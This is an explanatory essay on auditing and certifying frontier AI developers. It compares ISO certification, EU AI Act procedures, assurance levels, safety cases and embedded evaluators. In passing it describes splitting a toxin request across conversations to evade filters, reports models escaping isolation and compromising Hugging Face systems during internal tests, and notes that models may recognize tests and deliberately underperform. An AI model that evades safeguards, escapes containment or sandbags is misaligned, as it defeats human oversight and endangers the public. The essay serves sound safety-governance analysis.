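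A fall in minor incidents does not necessarily mean that catastrophes have become less likely. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had misread improving rates of personal injuries, such as falls and burns, as a sign that it was managing the risk of such accidents acceptably. Similarly, an AI developer could halve the number of rude or inaccurate answers from its model without making the model any less useful to someone who wants to make a toxin.

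Safety is also much harder to specify for an AI model than for a factory. A factory inspector can measure the width of an exit and count the people who need to use it. No checklist covers everything a general-purpose model must never do, because the same chemistry answer may help a student or a poisoner.

Tests cover only a small part of what users may ask. If testers try 3,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary use and get no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. A service that handles a million requests a day could still give almost 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation doesn't cover attackers, who choose their requests to find weak points. Even a developer that faithfully follows a requirement to "test before release" therefore can't get the assurance from it that a factory gets from a fire drill.

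### The case for process

The strongest argument for auditing a developer's process is that the process affects every model the developer builds, including future ones, whereas a test result covers one version under particular conditions. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from how models, computing hardware and company governance interact, so tests of a model alone can't support every safety claim. A model that passes its tests can still cause harm if the company gives it access to the wrong systems or ignores early warnings.

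A good process can make AI systems safer by helping developers learn from incidents. Suppose a user gets dangerous help from Example AI's assistant by spreading one request over 40 conversations. A developer without a process might only block the user, then find the same weakness two years later in a much more capable model. A developer with a good process would record how the user succeeded, find out why the monitoring missed it, add the method to the tests for the next model and check whether anyone else had used it. Developers can learn the same things from near misses.

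Clear authority to stop a release matters even more. If a tester finds a worrying result the evening before a launch, and the rules let the safety lead postpone any launch without anyone's permission, the tester only has to call the safety lead. Otherwise, the tester has to persuade several people who would all prefer the result to be wrong, and the model will probably come out on time. An auditor can check for this authority in an afternoon and, more usefully, ask when somebody last used it.

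A developer can also follow its process and still make a bad decision, because a weak test or a lax risk limit gives the safety lead no reason to stop the launch. The research on ISO 14001 suggests that a certificate doesn't show whether an organization uses the standard in its daily work. Customers should therefore ask the developer for an example of a release that it delayed or changed because of a safety finding. If a large developer has released a dozen models and can't give an example, it has either been very lucky or not looked hard enough for problems.

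Anthropic could point to the pause in general releases that it announced in November 2026. The pause shows that somebody at the company can stop a release, but not that certification played any part in the pause.

### How much a certificate should change a customer's mind

Invented numbers can illustrate how much someone could learn about one AI system from its developer's certificate. Suppose, for simplicity, that every system is either safe or unsafe, and that 60 out of 100 are safe. The developers of 90% of the safe systems and 70% of the unsafe ones hold certificates. The second figure is high because many developers of unsafe systems also have tidy procedures.

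| | Maker certified | Maker not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Unsafe systems | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Before looking for a certificate, a customer should give a system a 60% chance of being safe. Of the 82 systems from certified makers, 54 are safe, so a certificate raises the chance to about 66%. This is an improvement, but it should rarely lead a customer to accept a system they would have refused at 60%.

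The lack of a certificate is more informative. Only six of the 18 systems from uncertified developers (about 33%) are safe. With these numbers, a certificate works better as a minimum condition for suppliers than as a reason to trust them. That would change if many good developers didn't apply, for example because they were small or their customers didn't ask for a certificate.

The chance that a certified developer's system is safe depends mainly on how often makers of unsafe systems get certified. If better auditors and stricter criteria cut the share of these makers who pass from 70% to 30%, a certificate would raise the chance of safety from 60% to about 82%. For a certificate to raise it to 95%, only about 7% of them could pass. If makers of safe and unsafe systems passed equally often, the chance would stay at 60%, however much work the audits involved.

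The calculation also assumes that each system has its own certificate. In practice, if Example AI sells a safe model and an unsafe model within the same scope, both come with the same certificate, so it doesn't help a customer choose between them.

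## Combining a process audit with tests of the AI systems

In the invented market of 100 AI systems, a developer's certificate raised the chance that its system was safe from 60% to about 66%. A customer would learn more from tests of the systems themselves. Suppose an outside laboratory tests each one, and 95% of the safe systems and 30% of the unsafe ones pass. A system that passes then has about an 83% chance of being safe. If its developer also has a certificate, the chance is about 86%, provided the test's errors are independent of the audit's.

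The calculation that a certification audit adds only three percentage points assumes that each developer takes the test once, with the version it sells. If developers could submit three variants of a model and publish only a pass, about 66% of the unsafe systems would have a pass to publish, and a published pass would raise the chance that a system is safe to only about 70%. An auditor could find the failed attempts by comparing the laboratory's invoices with the developer's records. A process audit is most valuable for checking how the developer obtained its test results and whether it acted on them.

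### Product certification that reuses the certificate

According to the introduction to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 can include certification of the developer's AI management system. The product certifier can use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "to avoid double tests", but it must take responsibility for any earlier results it relies on and satisfy itself that whoever produced them was competent.

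Example AI would therefore not need a second audit of its incident procedure, and the certifier could spend the time on the model. The scheme's owner would still have to specify the tests, and a laboratory would have to run them. After certification, the laboratory could repeat some tests through an ordinary paid account, so that Example AI couldn't prepare a special version of the model for the laboratory.

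The certificate would cover only the named version and the listed requirements. This could work well for a tool that sorts job applications, where a scheme can set maximum error rates for different groups of applicants. For a general-purpose model, the scheme would need a limit on dangerous capability, which neither ISO/IEC nor any regulator has set. It would also need a rule on which updates require new tests. Without that rule, a developer with 15 releases a year would soon be selling uncertified versions.

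### The medical device model and the EU AI Act

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires both kinds of evidence for riskier devices. A notified body, an outside organization designated by a national authority, audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews technical files that describe the devices' design, risks and test results. It reviews the file for every device in the highest class, such as heart valves, and a representative sample of files for most devices in the middle classes. It also tests products against their files during unannounced visits, and PIP's implants would probably have failed such a test.

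The AI Act offers two ways to assess whether a high-risk system complies with its requirements. In one, set out in Annex VI, the provider does all the checking. It verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match that documentation.

Under Annex VII, a notified body approves and periodically audits the provider's quality management system, and examines the AI system's technical documentation. It can access the training and test data where relevant. If it is dissatisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also ask for access to the trained model and its parameters, after trying other reasonable means. The certificate covers a particular system for its intended purpose. The notified body must assess changes that could affect compliance.

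Few AI systems will go through Annex VII. It is meant for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or infer their emotions. Providers of these systems may choose Annex VI instead if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Providers of systems for the other listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, follow Annex VI, which requires no outside body. AI in regulated products goes through the product's own procedure.

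Separate rules apply to general-purpose models. The AI Office can demand documents from their developers and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The code of practice also calls for external evaluators. But no notified body has to approve a general-purpose model before its release, even if the model helps people make a toxin, though a face recognition system may need an outside certificate.

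### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues recommend that specialist auditors examine the whole company, because an audit of one part can be accurate and still mislead. For example, a developer may protect its public product well but store its model weights carelessly.

Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The table gives January 2026 estimates of cost and readiness.

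| Level | Access the auditors need | Time and rough cost | Readiness | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several model versions through an API, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training logs; computing records; release decisions; staff from several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
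| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with major investment | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | The above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with major investment | Entirely new methods of evasion |

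At AAL-1, the auditors test the model but take most of the company's statements on trust. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they also repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and ask staff how managers really make release decisions. An AAL-2 audit is much closer to what a customer would want, but it takes months, whereas Example AI's certification audit would take 17.5 days.

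Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They regard AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. The dates for these two levels depend on research that might not succeed, so a certification scheme shouldn't rely on them.

The proposal also ties each finding to the conditions it assumes. Auditors would record the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model. If Example AI loosened its filter or gave the model web search, any finding that depended on the old settings would be flagged or downgraded until the auditors had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year and releases as they happen, while software monitored the model's behaviour for changes.

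This rule would help a reader far more than a certificate valid for three years, but the industry has no agreed definition of a material change. A finding might lapse the day after publication if every adjusted setting counted, and a developer that decided what counted could keep an outdated finding in force. The auditors should define which changes count before they start testing.

### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

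A compliance review like the one Homewood and colleagues propose covers less, because it only checks whether the developer followed its safety framework. The reviewer sees test results if the framework requires tests, but doesn't have to decide whether the tests were good enough. The review's conclusion is therefore much like that of a certification audit that includes the framework among its criteria.

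The best-known published reviews of a developer's risk work examine the argument in a risk report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version dated 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and METR published a review of each. This kind of review is more useful than a process audit to a reader who wants to know about the model, but it doesn't establish that the company followed every step of its framework.

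For a 2025 pilot review, METR received an internal critique of an Anthropic risk report, sample data from the company's tests and the evidence behind one of its threshold decisions. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm, on a checklist, the assumptions that mattered most to the argument. METR could not publish the answers, so readers have to trust its judgement that they were satisfactory. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

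### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given use. The developer usually writes it, and a regulator or independent reviewer challenges it. For Example AI, the main claim might be that its assistant, with its filter on, does not give beginners meaningful help in making a toxin. The argument could rest on four supporting claims:

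- The filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests.
- Monitoring catches most of those that get through.
- Customers cannot reach a version without the filter.
- Thieves cannot copy the weights.

The claims about the filter and monitoring need tests, which process evidence can't replace. Auditors can support the other two claims by examining access rights, deployment logs and security procedures.

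Laying out the argument also exposes its assumptions. If the filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and monitoring is expected to catch 90% of the rest, one in 1,000 should get past both. But a user who spreads a request over many conversations might defeat both. In the worst case, monitoring would catch none of the requests that got past the filter, and one in 100 would succeed. A reviewer who sees the argument can ask for a test of whether spreading out requests works.

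In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigations. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

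Even aviation has had bad safety cases. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An AI developer whose previous models caused no known disaster could easily make the same assumption. The reviewer of a developer's safety case should therefore have the authority to reject it and some reward for finding its weakest step.

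### One release under each approach

Suppose Example AI follows its procedures exactly and releases version 8 of its assistant on 1 March 2027. The assistant's filter blocks direct requests for help with a toxin but fails when a user spreads the request over several conversations. Two hundred researchers use a version without the filter. On 15 March, the company adds web search.

The table assumes that each approach applies to this model, although Annex VII would not.

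| Approach | What a reader would probably learn | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone | The company has procedures for testing and release, and auditors found them in use | Any weakness in the filter |
| Product certificate | Version 8 passed the scheme's tests | The weakness, unless the scheme tests split requests; the researchers' version |
| Annex VII | A notified body accepted the quality system and the technical file | The test results and the reasons for accepting them |
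| AAL-1 audit | Outside testers spent several weeks on the model, and what they found | The researchers' version, if the company left it out |
| AAL-2 audit | The auditors repeated some of the company's tests and checked the release decision | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample |
| Compliance review | The company followed its framework | The weakness, if the framework doesn't mention split requests |
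| Published safety case | Which claims the company relies on and the evidence for each | Evidence that the company leaves out |

A reader would learn most from the AAL-2 audit, especially if the auditors published the safety case with their objections. The compliance review and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would look excellent, because Example AI did everything it had promised. Adding web search would invalidate the AAL findings that depended on the old configuration. Under Annex VII, the notified body would have to assess the change if it could affect compliance. The other approaches would need a similar rule, or readers would keep relying on tests of a product that had changed after two weeks.

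### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It points out that a model can cause serious harm during internal use, that much of the risk depends on the company's controls, and that models may recognize a test and behave differently.

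A recent incident supports the argument, because even a perfect test of the released version could not have prevented it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during the company's internal cybersecurity tests, its models, running with reduced safeguards, bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face, the paper notes.

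Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

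OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing assessments by four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' controls during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

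The conditions evaluators work under matter as much as the number of evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

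Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the promise. Apollo's work resembles parts of an AAL-2 audit in its length and access, but it covers only a few questions about the company.

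Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the arrangement at Anthropic altogether. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed such ties itself. The objection about access is the hardest to answer, because an evaluator who can lose access has a reason to avoid offending the developer. But it doesn't make METR's findings worthless, since evidence that a model is dangerous would remain evidence even if Anthropic then ended the arrangement.

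*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a weakness that criminals could exploit, but it should have a fixed limit, and the final report should describe the original problem as well as the repair.

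### Proposals for mandatory outside testing

Voluntary access does not help when a developer refuses to grant it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators for all frontier companies. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would go further. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out the details.

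Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or put one into internal use. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test models for risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, further training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to check safety practices. The two remaining principles concern the pace of development, including a limit on how soon a much more capable model may help build its successors.

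A certification body that finds a dangerous release can only withhold its certificate. The power to block a model would fill this gap, which is the largest in certification. Licensing would also give evaluators authority that does not depend on the developer's goodwill. Stanton's account leaves open who would choose and pay the evaluators. If developers chose them from a list of licensees, the incentives that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat could distort these evaluations too.

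Critics object partly to the source of the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September version, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition can produce a race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is winning that race. Karpf also questions whether the industry should regulate itself. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

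Amodei partly answers Karpf in his November essay, where he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution and calls for binding law. Karpf's suspicion is still reasonable, since a market leader can afford the tests more easily than a new competitor can. Legislators can address this by writing the requirements themselves and applying them according to a model's capabilities. Their chances of passing such a law are uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation of AI.

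### Cost, secrecy and immature tests

A separate AAL-1 audit for each of 15 releases would cost $4.5 million to $9 million a year. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the level above which SB 53's main duties apply, that is 0.9% to 1.8% of revenue. The expense is considerable but hardly prohibitive, and closely related models could share much of the testing. A laboratory of 20 people might not be able to pay. If its model is equally dangerous, exempting it would defeat the purpose of the audits, so it would be better to pay for its audit from a public fund or a levy on larger developers.

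Skilled people may be harder to find than money. METR announced on its website in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, though METR also has other projects to fund. But METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a legal requirement for every frontier developer would create far more work than a few small teams can do. Legislators could start with the most capable models and extend the requirement as more evaluators qualify.

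The need for secrecy is a stronger objection, because each evaluator with deep access gives thieves another target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for access to public models and later probed METR's public systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment.

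On-site work, however, may let the developer watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues propose secure environments that protect each side's information from the other. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tried such an arrangement, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Until it works for large models, evaluators could reveal some test questions only on the last day and replace them afterwards.

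Because the tests are immature, a pass supports only limited conclusions. The testers may lack the skill to bring out an ability, or the model may deliberately underperform when it recognizes a test. AAL-2 auditors would look for such underperformance by examining the model's internals, but they could not rule it out. A failure is more informative, because testers who get working instructions for a toxin have shown that the model can provide them, however crude the test.

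Regulators can therefore act on failures before the tests are good enough to prove safety. In the invented market, 28 of the 40 unsafe systems and three of the 60 safe ones fail the test. Blocking every system that failed would delay three safe products and leave 12 unsafe ones on sale. The developers of those three safe products should be able to appeal and have a different team repeat the test, with every attempt recorded.
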